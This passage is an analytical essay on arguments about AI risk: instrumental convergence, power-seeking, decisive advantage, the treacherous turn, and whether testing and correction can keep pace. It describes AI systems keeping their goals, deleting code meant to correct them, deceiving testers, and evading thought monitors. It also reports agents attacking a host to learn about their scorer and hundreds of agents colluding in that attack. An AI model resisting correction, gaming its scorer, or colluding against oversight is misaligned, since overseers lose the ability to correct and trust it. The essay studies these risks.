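Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. Such an agent may care about how it acts as well as what results. If it is calculating digits of pi, for example, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to dismantle humanity, even if the extra matter would be useful. Random desires are as likely to favour one of any two acts as the other.

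Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to make choices that lead to further choices. As an example of the last tendency, suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first only 10% of the time.

But an agent that prefers to have further choices may risk its survival to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it will probably play, because only one plan begins with staying safe and many begin with a round of roulette.

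An agent's bias towards keeping its desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list. In Gallow's simplest case, the agent can keep its desires and then choose A or B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Two of these three results require it to keep its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue one of its own goals. This may be correct about rationality, but it offers little protection from a maximiser, because a maximiser deciding whether to change its goal scores the change by its present goal, and usually scores it badly.

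### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, judges Bostrom's first step more favourably. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has random goals that concern only final outcomes.

Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a working agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if someone had switched it off. Tarsney's results are stronger than Gallow's partly because he assumes the agent is indifferent to how it reaches an outcome.

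Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no general answer about which gives more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The better position depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

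| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is most useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal. In a world of many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, so predicting its behaviour depends much more on its goals. He does not argue that real systems will have random goals, or work out when gaining power requires taking it from others. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

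For a system with a small or short-lived goal, very little may count as power. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes, the only outcomes that matter are success and failure, so power is useful only if it raises the chance of success. The agent needs enough money for the milk and ten minutes without interruption, and having these takes nothing from anyone else. An army would add almost nothing, and after the deadline no amount of power is useful, except in the unlikely case that the agent's clock is wrong.

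How long a goal lasts can matter more than how ambitious it is. A system that must keep one painting undamaged for ever has a modest goal but a permanent reason to guard against fire, thieves and anyone who might switch it off.

### Getting far enough ahead

Bostrom's second step requires what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Readers of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed how large that lead would have to be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. (The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller multiple.)

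Another reader replied that a system need not outproduce everyone, because it could steal, impersonate companies or stop its opponents from coordinating. Others cited the Aztec and Inca empires, which the Spanish conquered with a few hundred men. The Spanish had many local allies and the accidental help of disease, but Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

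Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a firm growing rich through AI was more likely to have its assets seized than to take everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if the gains surprised most of the world. Without such gains, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Rapid gains are the most important condition on Bostrom's second step, since slower ones would give rivals and governments time to respond.

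A system could cause a catastrophe without achieving domination. If it destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack, nobody could undo the result. It would need access to something sufficiently destructive, but it wouldn't need a lasting lead over everyone else.

### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over

Many critics expect trial and correction to prevent this. In one version, which Danaher calls the safety test objection, developers could test an AI thoroughly in a restricted setting and release it only if it behaved well. They would find the loopholes while the system was still too weak to do much with them.

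Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital article *Context disaster* that a system's circumstances change as it becomes more capable. He calls it a context change problem when good behaviour during development fails to carry over to the new circumstances. Similarly, drawing balls from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee only about that barrel.

A system can become harmful as it grows more capable without having hidden anything. In Bostrom's story, an AI pleases its sponsor in ordinary ways until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Among the options open to a weak system, the one with the highest expected score on its objective may leave people better off than if they had never run it. When the system later has more options, the one with the highest expected score may leave them much worse off. Patches from the testing period may also fail, since the larger set of options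 is more likely to contain a close substitute for whatever they ruled out.

A capable optimiser can also disable the means of correcting its objective. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its objective. The code works throughout development. Then a more capable version of the AI infers that the code can only reduce how well it achieves its current objective, and deletes the code.

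A different problem arises if the system knows that its makers want something else and behaves well only while they can still correct it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Danaher worried that if we take the possibility seriously, no amount of evidence could show that an AI was safe. Yudkowsky compares the situation to dealing with someone who has promised you a billion dollars on Wednesday but could steal ten billion from you instead. Asking them for five-dollar bills all Tuesday won't show whether you can trust them, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest person.

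The comparison is convincing for a system that plans ahead, intends to deceive and can recognise a test. It applies much less to a system that simply hasn't found the harmful option, because testers can give it more options under controlled conditions and see what it does. If a system might be deceptive, Yudkowsky suggests monitoring its thoughts to record the first intention to hide something before the system can conceal it. That will become harder if models get better at evading such monitors, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests.

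### Whether correction can keep pace

Both sides expect a system to pass its tests before release, so a clean test record doesn't settle the dispute. After that, the critics expect milder failures to appear first and developers to learn enough from them to prevent serious ones, whereas Yudkowsky expects some of the worst failures to appear only when a system gains options that no earlier version had.

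The many early warnings so far support the critics' prediction that warnings will come. For example, researchers had seen o3 edit the file that stored a chessboard well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer. But the warnings didn't prevent the attack. Developers also need to find a working fix before the next system is ready. The lower cheating rates of some newer models suggest that developers can do this for kinds of cheating they know about.

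The critics have a stronger case if capability grows gradually, because each version has only a few new options and testers can compare it with the last. The testers would still have to measure true value, not just the score. If capability jumps, a system may pass from harmless options to disastrous ones without anyone testing the stages in between, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

Having many systems could help too. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a reader of Grace's guide transcribed, Omohundro proposed a large community of people and AIs living under a shared constitution. AIs would monitor other AIs, because humans would be too slow. This works only if the monitors object when they see something wrong. In the July incident, hundreds of agents that found out about the attack joined it. A thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw, and they would then behave more like one system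 with many chances to act on it than like rivals that check one another.

Whether people can reverse a system's actions matters as much as how often they catch its mistakes. Suppose each of 20 successive systems has one new dangerous loophole, and testers have an independent 95% chance of finding each one before release. On average they will miss one, and they can repair the damage if it is reversible. If any miss would cause permanent damage, their chance of getting through all 20 systems safely is about 36%. Raising the detection rate to 99.5% would increase that to about 90%, but nobody can yet measure the detection rate for loopholes that only a more capable system could find. Developers can be more certain of which actions are irreversible, and could require human approval for those even when a system has passed every test.
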